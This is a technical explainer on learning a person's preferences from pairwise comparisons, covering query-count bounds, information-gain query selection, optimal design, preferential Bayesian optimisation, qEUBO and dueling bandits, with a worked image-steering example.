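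A lower bound on entropy gives a lower bound on error, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. If each of the d coordinates has variance v, the entropy is at most (d/2)·log₂(2πe·v). The entropy must also be at least −i, so v is at least 2^(−2i/d)/(2πe). Summing over the d coordinates gives the bound. It also holds when the coordinates are correlated or have unequal variances, because the total variance for a given entropy is smallest when they are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

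To find the number of queries for a given accuracy, divide the bound by d and set it to a mean squared error of 0.001 per coordinate. Since 2πe is about 17.1, this requires 2^(−2i/d) = 0.0171, and so

i/d = ½ · log₂(1/0.0171) ≈ 2.9.

A search therefore needs at least about 2.9 queries per dimension, or about 12 queries for 4 dimensions. Some generators work on a compressed image with roughly 16,000 values, and a search over that many dimensions would need at least about 47,000 queries.

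A squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03, or 3 per cent of each feature's range, which might be good enough for the brightness of a sky. A typical error of 0.001 would require at least 7.9 queries per dimension, or about 32 queries for 4 dimensions and 127,000 for 16,000. Each halving of the typical error requires at least one more query per dimension.

### Why dimension matters more than cleverness

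A simple strategy comes close to the bound if the rater never makes mistakes and the program can generate any pair of outputs. The program estimates one feature at a time by showing outputs that differ only in that feature and halving the remaining range with each answer. Reaching a mean squared error of 0.001 per feature takes 14 queries for 4 features, against a minimum of 12, and about 53,000 for 16,000 features, against a minimum of 47,000. In both cases, no strategy could save more than about half a query per feature.

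A program that chooses questions badly can still waste many of them, as the results for fixed sets show. But once it adapts sensibly, the number of features largely determines whether a search is feasible. At five seconds per answer, 12 queries take a minute and 47,000 take about 65 hours. Fifty two-way choices could locate a target to this accuracy in at most 17 dimensions.

In Jamieson and Nowak's example of an eye test, an optician has millions of possible prescriptions to choose from but can find a good one with a handful of "better or worse?" questions. They attribute this to the optician's understanding of the space of prescriptions. A few quantities, such as the strength of the lens, describe that space, so the number of possible prescriptions hardly affects how many questions the optician needs.

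A program can also reduce the number of queries by starting with less uncertainty. If Alice's written description narrows every feature to half its range, the starting entropy falls by one bit per dimension, and the minimum falls by one query per dimension. For 4 features at the accuracy above, the minimum drops from 12 queries to about 8. For 16,000 features, it is still about 31,000. A practical search over images therefore has to use far fewer dimensions than the generator does, and image-steering methods reduce the number in several ways.

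More informative answers also help. Picking the best of four outputs can yield up to two bits, which halves the minimum number of queries, although the rater has to look at more images each time. *Feedback Descent* (2025), on improving text through comparisons accompanied by written reasons, analyses two idealised extremes. The number of queries would not depend on the dimension if each answer revealed the full direction of improvement, but would grow in proportion to it if each answer revealed only the slope along one randomly chosen coordinate. Written reasons presumably fall between these extremes, and a rater who can't describe the target may have trouble giving useful ones.

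### Costs that the bound leaves out

The bound is based on a maximum of one bit of information per answer, but noisy answers carry less. In the worked example, both answers to the first query were equally likely, but with k = 10 the answer carried only 0.18 bits on average. If no query in a search carried more than that, the same proof would show that the search needs at least 16 queries per dimension, or about 65 for 4 dimensions.

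The problem also gets worse as the search goes on. Once all the probable targets lie close to the halfway plane, the rater's answer is nearly random, whichever of them is the true target. The program could compensate by showing outputs that are further apart, but only if raters can still compare them reliably.

Canal and colleagues give an upper limit for one of their own strategies that includes this cost. Let ε measure the volume of the posterior, scaled to a single dimension, and let s be the steepness of the least sharp cut that the program uses. The expected number of queries needed to shrink the posterior to ε is then at most of the order of

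d·log(1/ε) + (d²/(ε·s²))·log(1/ε).

The first term grows in the same way as the lower bound. The second is a penalty for noise that disappears as the cuts become perfectly sharp. Canal and colleagues suspect that the lower bound lacks such a penalty only because of how they proved it. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) supports this suspicion with a lower bound that depends on both dimension and noise, for the related problem of minimising an unknown function using comparisons. The limit on how much one comparison can help distinguish two possible functions falls with the square of the noise scale, so doubling the noise can quadruple the number of comparisons required. Repeating a question and taking a majority vote is one response to noise, but it also uses queries.

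A restricted set of pairs can make the required accuracy impossible to reach. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) proves that if all the remaining queries vary only certain directions in the feature space, the answers cannot change the probability distribution over the other directions, given a position along the tested ones. Suppose a program has to estimate four independent features of a face but never shows two faces with different hair colours. The variance for hair colour then stays at its starting value of 1/12, or 0.083. Even if the program learned the other three features perfectly, the average variance over the four would be 0.021, about twenty times the target of 0.001. If hair colour and age were correlated in the prior, learning the age would reduce the uncertainty about hair colour somewhat, but further answers about age would soon stop helping. Measuring progress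 by the volume of the posterior can hide this failure, because a posterior that is very thin in three directions has a small volume however long it is in the fourth.

The bound also measures error only within the chosen feature space, which may leave out something the rater cares about. Jamieson and Nowak's test on 100 audio signals gives some idea of the size of this problem. They placed the signals on a map based on human judgements of similarity, then checked how often distances on the map failed to match people's judgements of which of two signals was closer to a third. The mismatch rate was 23 per cent with two dimensions and 21 per cent with three. Some of these mismatches may come from inconsistent judgements rather than missing features. Adding the third dimension also raised the share of all pairs that their error-tolerant algorithm had to query from 14.5 to 18.5 per cent, an increase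 of about a quarter.

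## Choosing the next query

In the worked example, a choice between outputs at 0.4 and 0.6 gave the program 0.18 bits of information, although a two-way choice can give a full bit. Part of the shortfall is due to the rater's unreliability and part to the pair, which the program chooses. To choose well, it needs a score that it can calculate for each candidate query before the rater answers.

### Information gain

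The usual score is information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. Calculating it directly would be slow, because the program would have to update the posterior for both possible answers to every candidate pair. A standard identity gives a shortcut. What the answer reveals about the target equals what the target would reveal about the answer, so

information gain = H(answer) − average over targets of H(answer given the target).

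Here H(answer) is the uncertainty of the predicted answer when the program knows only the posterior, and the average is the uncertainty that would remain if it also knew the target. When the rater picks one output with probability P, the entropy of the answer is

h(P) = −P·log₂P − (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 bit at P = 0.5, 0.47 bits at P = 0.9 and zero when the answer is certain.

In the worked example, the target is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, and k = 10. Averaged over these targets, the probability that the rater picks 0.4 is one half, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Given the target, the entropy is 0.65 bits for a target of 0.1 or 0.9, 0.89 bits for 0.3 or 0.7, and 1 bit for 0.5. These average 0.82 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 bits.

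Suppose the program shows 0.49 and 0.51 instead. The predicted answer is again an even split, with an uncertainty of 1 bit. But the rater now picks each output with a probability between 0.46 and 0.54 whatever the target is, so knowing the target would barely help to predict the answer, and the information gain is only 0.002 bits. An even split is useful only when it comes from the program's uncertainty about the target rather than the rater's inability to tell the outputs apart.

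A rule that selects only for even odds cannot distinguish these two cases. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) make this point in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* about a related task, in which a program builds a map of objects by asking people whether object a is more similar to b or to c. People may split evenly on a question because the three objects are identical or have nothing in common. Once the program has learned that they do, there is no reason to ask the question again.

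A rule from robotics has the same flaw. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe a method that picks the query guaranteed to remove the most posterior volume, whichever answer the person gives. If the rater is noisy, an answer multiplies each target's probability by the chance of that answer given that target. The shares of volume removed by the two possible answers add up to one, so the most any pair can guarantee is a half, and a pair of identical outputs guarantees exactly that. The rule can still work if the program only considers clearly different pairs. In a driving simulator, the car drove erratically before any queries, followed its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues chose information gain because it accounts for how easily the person can answer. Information gain gives a pair of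 identical outputs the lowest possible score.

Choosing pairs by information gain also takes less computation than choosing them to minimise the expected squared error. Canal and colleagues explain that the expected error requires fresh samples from the posterior for every candidate pair and every possible answer, whereas information gain can use the same batch of samples for all of them. Even so, their 10,000 foods form about 50 million pairs, so they score only a random subset, in some simulations one pair in a thousand.

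The program may need to learn something other than the target itself. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes. The method scores each query by how much the answer would reveal about treatment effects in a given population, and ignores other details of the clinicians' preferences.

### Two rules that approximate information gain

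In the ideal-point model, a user's choice between two outputs p and q is evidence about which side of the plane halfway between them contains the user's ideal point. Canal and colleagues propose two rules for choosing this plane.

The equiprobable, maximum-variance rule first finds the direction in which the posterior is widest and sets the cut perpendicular to it. It then slides the cut along that direction until each answer has a predicted probability of one half. Even odds make the answer as uncertain as possible, and cutting across the widest direction leaves many probable targets far from the cut, where the rater answers reliably.

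To measure the width, let σ be the standard deviation of 2(p − q)·w under the posterior, where w is the target. Then kσ is the standard deviation of the log-odds of the answer. For any c between 0 and 1, an equiprobable query has

information gain ≥ (1 − c)·(1 − h(logistic(c·k·σ/2))).

The proof uses the posterior's single-peaked shape, which limits how much probability can lie near the cut. The target has probability at most c of lying in the band around the cut where the log-odds are smaller than ckσ/2. Outside this band, the rater answers correctly with probability at least logistic(ckσ/2).

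Their mean-cut, maximum-variance rule uses the same direction but puts the cut through the posterior mean, so the two answers are only roughly equally likely. If kσ is large, each answer has a probability between about 0.37 and 0.63, and the query still gains at least 0.95 bits. In the worked example, the posterior mean after the first answer is 0.36. Given two outputs 0.2 apart and centred on that mean, the rater would choose the lower one with probability 0.51.

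The table gives the information gain in bits that the two proofs guarantee, with the best choice of c for the equiprobable rule.

| kσ | Equiprobable | Mean-cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Without limit | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The mean-cut values in the first two rows are higher because the proof is tighter, not because the queries are better. Applying the same argument to equiprobable queries would give 0.53 and 0.95 bits. Both guarantees are weak when raters are noisy. With a target equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and k = 10, comparing 0.4 with 0.6 yields 0.19 bits, but the equiprobable formula guarantees only 0.009. The mean-cut formula guarantees nothing when kσ is below about 6.

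When the outputs come from a fixed collection, the program can rarely place the cut in exactly the ideal position, so it scores each pair as kσ minus a penalty and picks the pair with the highest score. For the equiprobable rule, the penalty grows as the answer probability moves away from one half. Calculating that probability requires averaging over all the posterior samples for every pair, so this rule takes about as long to compute as information gain. It is easier to analyse, though, and the previous section's upper limit on the number of queries applies to it.

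Only the mean-cut rule saves time, because its penalty is the distance from the posterior mean to the cut. The program calculates the mean and covariance once per round, then does a short calculation for each pair. With four features, 1,000 samples and 50,000 candidate pairs, information gain takes on the order of 200 million steps, while the mean-cut rule takes fewer than one million.

In simulations, this shortcut reduced accuracy only slightly. Canal and colleagues built a map of foods from 958,479 human judgements of similarity, placed simulated raters' targets on it at random, and ran 50 searches of 80 queries for each method. Both rules estimated the target about as accurately as information gain did. All three were substantially more accurate than random pairs, which in turn were more accurate than the two earlier adaptive methods. They also drew sets of 15 foods and compared how the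 estimated and true targets ranked them. The methods finished in the same order on this test, even though one of the earlier methods was designed for ranking. In these tests, unlike the earlier one with Gaussian noise, the program was given the correct model of the simulated raters' noise.

### Fisher information and optimal design

For linear utility, statisticians have a related theory called optimal design, which is about how to reach the required precision with as few measurements as possible. Its central quantity is Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at a given value of the unknown parameters. If the log-likelihood is sharply curved, a small change in the parameters makes the observed answers much less probable, so the answers determine the parameters precisely.

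Let z be the difference between the features of two outputs, so that the rater picks the first with probability P = logistic(w·z), where w is now the vector of weights. The Fisher information of the query is the matrix

P(1 − P)·z·zᵀ.

The factor P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25, when the odds are even. The matrix z·zᵀ carries information only about the direction in which the outputs differ. The program sums these matrices over all its queries, adds the inverse of the prior covariance, and inverts the total to get an approximate posterior covariance Σ.

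Since Σ is a matrix, a designer has to choose how to measure its size. Stanford's slides list three common criteria. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the posterior, A-optimal design minimises the average variance, and E-optimal design minimises the variance in the least certain direction. If a search never tests hair colour, the volume can still become small, but the E-optimal score will stay high because hair colour remains uncertain.

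Under the D-optimal criterion, the value of one more query is ln(1 + P(1 − P)·zᵀΣz). Suppose there are two features, the weight of each has a variance of 1, and every query has even odds (P = 0.5). A pair that differs by one unit in the first feature scores ln 1.25, or 0.22, and the answer reduces the variance of that weight to 0.8. Another pair like it would then score only 0.18, while a pair that differs by one unit in the second feature would still score 0.22. The program therefore moves on to the second feature without a separate rule for variety.

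The same formula works for ideal points, because their log-odds are also linear in the target. It becomes ln(1 + P(1 − P)·(kσ)²), which favours even odds and a large kσ, as Canal and colleagues' rules do. However, Fisher information depends on the current estimate of w, whereas information gain averages over the whole posterior. The two agree fairly well when kσ is small, but the D-optimal formula overestimates the gain when kσ is large. For example, if two outputs differ by 100 units in a feature whose weight has a variance of 1, and the current estimate gives even odds, the formula implies a gain of more than 5 bits, although the answer can carry at most one.

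### Why a constant noise level favours extreme pairs

Information gain never exceeds one bit, but it can also favour pairs that are too far apart. Tamuz and colleagues found that a logistic model fitted their similarity data well but was poor at choosing the next question. Their example is finding out whether someone's hair has length x or x + 1. The obvious question is which of those two lengths is closer, but the logistic model leads to a comparison with someone bald and someone with hair of length 2x + 1, a pair with the same midpoint, x + ½.

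Their logistic model uses a different measure of similarity, but the ideal-point formula with a constant k has the same problem. With x = 10 and k = 1, the formula predicts that a person with hair of length 10 gives the wrong answer 27 per cent of the time when the options are 10 and 11, but less than once in a billion times when they are 0 and 21. But 10 is almost equally far from 0 and 21, so many people would probably have to guess.

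The worked example shows how this changes the posterior. The five targets are still equally probable before the rater answers, and k is still 10, but the query is now 0 against 1 instead of 0.4 against 0.6, which leaves the halfway point at 0.5. If the rater picks the lower output, the posterior is as follows.

| Target | After choosing 0.4 over 0.6 | After choosing 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
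| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Under the model, the extreme query yields 0.75 bits, about four times as much as the original one, so a program that maximises information gain will choose it. This is the right choice if raters are as reliable as the model assumes when options are far apart. Otherwise, the program will draw a much stronger conclusion than the answer supports. For example, if the correct noise constant for the extreme pair is 2, the answer should make a target of 0.3 about 2.2 times as probable as 0.7. The program instead makes it 55 times as probable, so one wrong answer could take many later ones to correct.

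A noise constant that falls with distance removes the incentive. The next table gives the information gain in bits for three pairs centred on 0.5, under the three forms of k that Canal and colleagues suggest. The scales make k equal to 10 for the closest pair in every row.

| Form of k | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Normalised | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
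| Decaying | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Under the normalised form, the three queries are equivalent, so choosing 0 over 1 leads to the same posterior as choosing 0.4 over 0.6. Under the decaying form, the best pair is a moderate distance apart. Tamuz and colleagues solve the problem with a different model, in which the odds depend on the ratio of the two squared distances. For hair of length 10, the ratio model gives a 55 per cent chance of choosing the bald person over the person with hair of length 21, which is much more believable.

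A program could also ask raters how confident they are, but they can report this only after answering. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which tailors vibration patterns to a user's taste, therefore assumes a fixed noise level when it scores candidate pairs. To avoid pairs that would confuse the rater, a program has to predict the rater's confidence from the outputs before showing them.

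### Info-Synth: generating the pair directly

Nadagouda and colleagues' method, Info-Synth, makes such a prediction. In their model, the noise on each output grows with its squared distance from the target, and the choice probability also depends only on the ratio of the two distances. A rater answers unreliably when the outputs are nearly identical or when both are far from the target.

Info-Synth calculates where the two outputs should be instead of scoring a large pool of pairs. It treats the posterior as Gaussian and centers the pair on the posterior mean, so by symmetry each answer has a probability of exactly one half. It places the outputs on opposite sides of the mean, along the direction in which the posterior is widest.

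The remaining choice is the distance r from the mean to each output. Moving the outputs apart increases the difference between their distances from the target, but it also increases the noise. By a rough calculation, the best r is the square root of the posterior variance summed over all features. In the worked example, the prior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.08, so r is 0.28 and the outputs are at 0.22 and 0.78. With the mean of 0.36 and variance of 0.061 reached after the first answer, they would be at 0.12 and 0.61. The outputs therefore move closer together as the search narrows. The best r also depends on the noise level, so Info-Synth starts from the rough value and adjusts it numerically.

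The rough value of r can be too large when there are several features, because it adds up the variance of all of them while the outputs move along only one direction. With four features, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, r is 0.58, and the outputs would be at −0.08 and 1.08. A generator may not be able to produce outputs outside that range, so a practical search would have to limit r.

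If the program must choose from existing items, it could take the item nearest to each ideal output, but the resulting pair may have the wrong midpoint or direction. Nadagouda and colleagues instead filter whole pairs by how closely they match the ideal pair, and calculate the information gain only for those that remain.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested these methods in three settings. In one, with simulated raters and four features, Info-Synth located targets more accurately than random pairs did. An earlier method that also generates its pairs was about as accurate as Info-Synth when noise was very low, but clearly less accurate when noise was higher. The simulated answers came from the researchers' own noise model, and they acknowledge that the earlier method was not designed for it. They averaged the results over only five trials.

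The second test used recorded human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 128 features per summary. For three users, with 1,874, 1,010 and 837 recorded choices, the filtered search predicted preferences about as well as a search that scored every available pair, and it was faster.

In the third test, the program tuned three settings of a simulated robot's steering, and the robot followed the desired path most closely with Info-Synth in every scenario. An automated rater compared pairs of runs by how far the robot strayed from the path. The rater became more reliable as the difference between the runs grew, even when both were bad, so it didn't fit the confidence model. This is decent evidence that the method for placing pairs works even when its assumptions don't hold. But none of the tests measured how often people contradict themselves when comparing very different outputs, so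 the assumption behind the model remains plausible but unproven.

### When adaptive queries pay

At the start of a search with a noisy rater, the choice of pair makes only a modest difference. In the worked example, the best-centred pair (0.4 and 0.6) yields 0.18 bits, while the pair 0.2 and 0.4 yields 0.16 and the pair 0 and 0.2 yields 0.12. The choice matters more as the posterior narrows. If five reliable answers have confined the target to 1/32 of its range, only about one random cut in 32 falls inside the remaining interval, and the rest provide no information.

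In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) work out when an adaptive method saves comparisons in ranking items that have no known features. They score each item by its probability of beating another item chosen at random, and the task is to find the k items with the highest scores. In each round, their algorithm compares every undecided item with a random opponent and updates its estimated score. It stops testing an item once the item's score is clearly above or below the boundary between the top k and the rest, so the remaining comparisons go to the borderline items.

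To find the top k of n items, a fixed random design needs a number of comparisons proportional to n·log n/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the scores of items k and k + 1. It gives every item as many comparisons as the hardest ones need. The adaptive algorithm needs, up to logarithmic factors, the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all items, where Δᵢ is the gap between item i's score and the nearest score on the other side of the top-k boundary. For the top 10 of 100 items with evenly spaced scores, this sum is about 3.2/Δ², compared with 100/Δ² for the fixed design, or about 31 times fewer comparisons if constants and logarithms are ignored. The saving grows with the number of items and can reach a factor of about n.

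This saving disappears if the scores form two flat groups, with the top k items equally good and the rest equally bad. Every item is then equally hard to place, so the algorithm has no easy cases to drop. The Stanford course mentions that well-chosen comparisons can save 80 per cent of annotation cost, but no single figure can apply to both situations. Heckel and colleagues point to a survey in which the public compared policy proposals for New York City. The estimated scores were spread out, so the researchers expect an adaptive survey to need far fewer answers, although they did not run one.

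They also show that, as long as no comparison is close to certain, assuming a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model reduces the number of comparisons needed for this task by at most a logarithmic factor. In simulations with ten items, they replaced some of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers. Two algorithms designed for such models then needed many more comparisons and often picked the wrong item, while theirs remained accurate. The result does not apply to a search for an ideal point, where the known positions of the items let each answer rule out many rankings at once.

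Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, tried Heckel and colleagues' approach on a small problem and found almost no benefit. A language model judged which of two variables would be the more interesting basis for a prediction. The two datasets had five and seven variables. Sato estimated the true scores from 4,096 comparisons, then measured how close each method came with 8 to 256 comparisons. The adaptive method was about as accurate as counting wins in random pairs, because its wide confidence intervals left many cases undecided. Heckel and colleagues found that the intervals in their theory are much wider than necessary. With so few items, an adaptive method could save few comparisons. The test also measured the error in all the scores, whereas the algorithm is designed to sort items into groups.

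*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises a similar doubt about choosing comparisons adaptively when training modern language models. Sato also mentions a practical advantage of random pairs, which is that the program can send them all out at once, whereas an adaptive method has to wait for answers before choosing the next queries. This matters when the rater is a language model or a large crowd, but not for Alice, who can only answer one query at a time.

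## Finding the best output when the utility has no known form

The methods for choosing queries described so far mostly assume that utility is linear or falls with distance from one ideal point. Neither form can represent Alice's utility if she would be happy with her street at noon or at dusk but dislikes the flat light in between. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, describe a similar difficulty for an artist adjusting the surface of a rendered object, where the right amount of shine depends on the other settings. Preferential Bayesian optimisation handles such cases by assuming only that similar outputs have similar utilities.

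### A distribution over smooth functions

The usual way to express this assumption is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Under a Gaussian process, the utilities of any finite set of outputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly each two are correlated. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, give as a simple example the kernel

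K(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ℓ = 0.2, outputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.88, and outputs 0.4 apart have a correlation of only 0.14. Before the first answer, the program therefore allows for any smooth curve, including one with several peaks.

A choice model connects this distribution to the rater's answers. Chu and Ghahramani use the probit model, and Brochu and colleagues note that the logistic model could be used just as easily. Suppose the program shows outputs at 0.3 and 0.7 and the rater picks 0.3. With a prior variance of 1 and a logistic model with k = 1, the estimated utility rises from 0 to 0.32 at 0.3 and falls to −0.32 at 0.7. It also rises to 0.31 at 0.2, an output the rater has never seen, because 0.2 is close to 0.3, but it rises only to 0.12 at 0. A linear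 model would rate the output at 0 as the best, whereas the Gaussian process supports no strong conclusion about regions far from any comparison.

The exact posterior has no convenient formula. Each choice makes some combinations of utilities less probable without ruling them out, so the posterior is lopsided rather than Gaussian. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which finds the posterior's peak and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The posterior has only one peak, for the same reason as in the ideal-point model, even though the utility function may have many. In the example, the exact posterior mean of the difference in utility between the two outputs is 0.65 and the peak is at 0.61, so the approximation slightly underestimates the difference. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct outputs shown,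 but this is not a problem for a search of a few dozen queries.

Choosing the length scale ℓ is harder. If it is too long, the program will smooth over the dip between noon and dusk, and if it is too short, the program will learn almost nothing about other outputs from each answer. Chu and Ghahramani pick the value that best explains the recorded choices. Brochu and colleagues tried something similar but found it unsound with so few answers, and set the value by rules of thumb instead.

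### Learning the utility or finding its maximum

In the ideal-point model, finding the target also identifies the best output. When the utility has no known form, learning it everywhere takes much more work than finding its maximum. Asking Alice whether she prefers a mid-afternoon image to a midnight one improves the estimate of her utility, even though she wants neither. A criterion based on information gain about the whole function would still reward that query.

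Brochu and colleagues compared two query methods in simulations with 50 error-free choices per search. One tried to learn the whole function by querying wherever the estimate was most uncertain. The other tried to find the maximum, using a score called expected improvement. With two features, expected improvement had a smaller average error after 20 queries than the uncertainty method had after 50. With four features, it found the maximum, while the uncertainty method stopped improving early. Neither method found the maximum with six features, although expected improvement came closer. Brochu and colleagues consider more than 50 queries unacceptable for a real user.

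Expected improvement is the average amount by which an output's utility exceeds the best estimate so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the posterior for an output has mean μ and standard deviation s, and the best estimate so far is b, then

EI = (μ − b)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/s,

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and φ is the normal density. Take b = 1. An output with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008. Another with a mean of only 0.5 but a standard deviation of 0.8 scores 0.13, because it has a fair chance of being much better than the current best. The score therefore favours outputs that are probably good or still largely unknown, and ignores those that are almost certainly bad.

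### The expected utility of the best option

Expected improvement comes from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where each test returns a number. Measuring the current best again is of little use there if its value is already known. But a rater only compares outputs, and the most direct way to learn whether a new output beats the current best is to show the two together.

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, propose a score that takes this into account. For a query that shows q outputs, it is

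qEUBO = E[max(f(x₁), …, f(x_q))],

the expected utility of the best option shown. Suppose output A is known to have a utility of 1, and B and C have independent Gaussian utilities with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column of the table gives the expected utility of the output that the program would recommend after one error-free answer.

| Query | Expected improvement | qEUBO | Utility of the recommendation |
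|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| B and C | 0.08 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Under expected improvement, the program would compare B with C, since either might have a utility above 1. But the winner would have an expected utility of only 0.78, so the program would still recommend A. Comparing A with B could change the recommendation, because the program switches to B if B wins.

Astudillo and colleagues prove that when answers are error-free, the query that maximises qEUBO is the best one to ask if no more will follow. The program can always recommend whichever option the rater picks, so a query is worth at least its qEUBO. For any query, the outputs the program would recommend after each possible answer also form a query, whose qEUBO is at least the original query's value. Under logistic noise, the chosen query is worth at most 0.28/k less than the best query would be with error-free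 answers when there are two options, and at most 0.60/k less when there are four.

They also construct a case in which expected improvement never finds the best output, however many queries it uses. A simulation based on the same idea started with many comparisons between one good output and random alternatives. Expected improvement stalled, while qEUBO kept improving. This matters because people often begin with a version that is already fairly good.

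With two options per query, qEUBO did best in five of six simulated problems with four to seven features. Some drew on human data, such as preferences among 100 kinds of sushi and 100 judgements of which of two animations looked more like fire, but a program generated all the answers during the searches. Each search began with four random queries per feature and continued for 150 more, about three times what Brochu and colleagues would ask of a person. Showing four options instead of two reduced the number of queries needed for a given accuracy, but going from four to six helped less consistently. Rajagopalan and colleagues use a similar multi-choice search to steer an image generator.

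### Dueling bandits

Related work on dueling bandits drops even the assumption that similar outputs have similar utilities. In a dueling bandit problem, the program has a finite set of options, shows two in each round and learns which one wins. The usual measure of success is regret, the total loss from showing options other than the best. If the best option would beat the first one shown 60 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent, its margins over an even contest are 0.1 and 0.3, so the regret for that round is their average, 0.2. Showing the best option against itself adds no regret but provides no information, so the program has to accept some regret to learn.

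This measure suits a person testing walking patterns in a powered exoskeleton, who has to walk with every bad suggestion. Alice loses only a few seconds on a bad image, so she cares about simple regret, the gap in utility between the best output and the one recommended at the end.

Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, study the second goal when each query shows K of n items and the rater picks one. Their algorithm finds an item within ε of the highest utility, with probability at least 1 − δ, in a number of queries of the order of

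(n/(c²·ε²))·log(K/δ).

The constant c depends on the noise distribution and measures how strongly a difference in utility shifts the odds between two items, regardless of which other items appear with them. The result holds for Gumbel noise, which produces the softmax, and for Gaussian and several other kinds of noise. Saha and Gopalan also prove that no algorithm can do much better in terms of n, K and c.

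Larger sets do not reduce this number. When each query shows ten nearly equal items, each item appears in more queries but wins only about one in ten of them, so every query still produces a single win. The simulations with qEUBO benefited from larger sets because many of their options differed clearly and the program also used each choice to learn about similar outputs. Without such sharing, the search needs many queries. For 100 items and ε = 0.1, n/ε² alone is 10,000, and an image generator can produce far more than 100 images.

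### Readable models and earlier users

A Gaussian process can find an output the rater likes without showing why they like it. *DT-PBO* (2026) replaces it with a decision tree, which divides outputs by simple tests, such as whether a sushi's oiliness is above some level. For each test, the program counts how often the winner and loser of a comparison fall on opposite sides. If only the winner is above the level in six of ten comparisons, only the loser is above it in one, and both fall on the same side in three, the test scores (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The program splits the outputs using the test with the highest score, repeats the process within each group, and estimates a utility for each final group. It then uses qEUBO to choose the next pair to compare.

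On eight simulated problems with two to six features and error-free answers, the tree did better than two Gaussian-process methods on three, about as well on three and worse on two. It was strongest when utility changed abruptly, and it ran 10 to 400 times faster. It performed poorly on smooth utilities with more than seven features. In a test with real rankings of ten sushi, both the tree and a Gaussian process found the favourite in fewer than nine questions about 70 per cent of the time. That is a modest saving, because a simple knockout among ten items takes nine questions if the answers are consistent. The tree's main attraction is that it turns choices into something close to a written specification, which the rater can read and object to, although it can only use features that somebody has already named.

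Preference data from earlier users can also shorten a search. Li, Liao and Holz (2025), in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, keep a separate Gaussian process for each earlier user and give more weight to users whose predicted choices agree with the current user's. These weights shrink as the current user gives more answers. Participants chose one image from a gallery in each round, which provided more information than a choice between two images.

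Participants adjusting a photograph to a theme such as "warm" needed an average of 9.54 rounds without earlier data, 7.41 with data from other themes, and 5.86 with data from people who had worked on the same theme. For lighting in virtual reality, earlier data reduced the average from 6.85 to 4.05. Savings of about 40 per cent are large, and this evidence is stronger than the simulations above because real people judged the results. But people broadly agree about what looks warm, whereas earlier users know nothing about Alice's street. Their choices could help with its light and colour but not with the position of the houses.

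### Where the search breaks down

A Gaussian process learns about an output from comparisons of similar outputs, and outputs quickly become dissimilar as features are added. With a length scale of ℓ = 0.2, two random outputs a typical distance apart have a correlation of about 0.12 with one feature, 0.02 with two and 0.000004 with six. A longer length scale slows this drop but assumes a smoother utility.

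*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) searches only near the best output so far. In one of its methods, the search region grows after several new outputs in a row beat the current best and shrinks after several failures. In simulations with 8 to 96 features, local methods did best when there were many features and utility changed quickly. But they used ten queries per feature, or 960 for the largest problem, so these results are more relevant to automated raters than to people.

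Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that linear models, after a geometric transformation of the search space, matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions. Their program received numerical measurements instead of pairwise choices, with more than 20,000 measurements in some tasks. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that harder problems need more flexible models.

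The search is harder when good outputs lie in several separate regions. The function that Brochu and colleagues used has three peaks along each feature, so it has nine peaks with two features and 729 with six. The failure with six features may therefore be due as much to the number of peaks as to the number of features. A program that has found a good image set at noon may never try one set at dusk, especially if it searches locally. Menn and colleagues found that local methods starting from only two outputs could get stuck on a poor peak. Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, address the problem Bıyık raised, of a rater who switches between utilities. A single Gaussian process would blur these utilities together even if each had only one peak.

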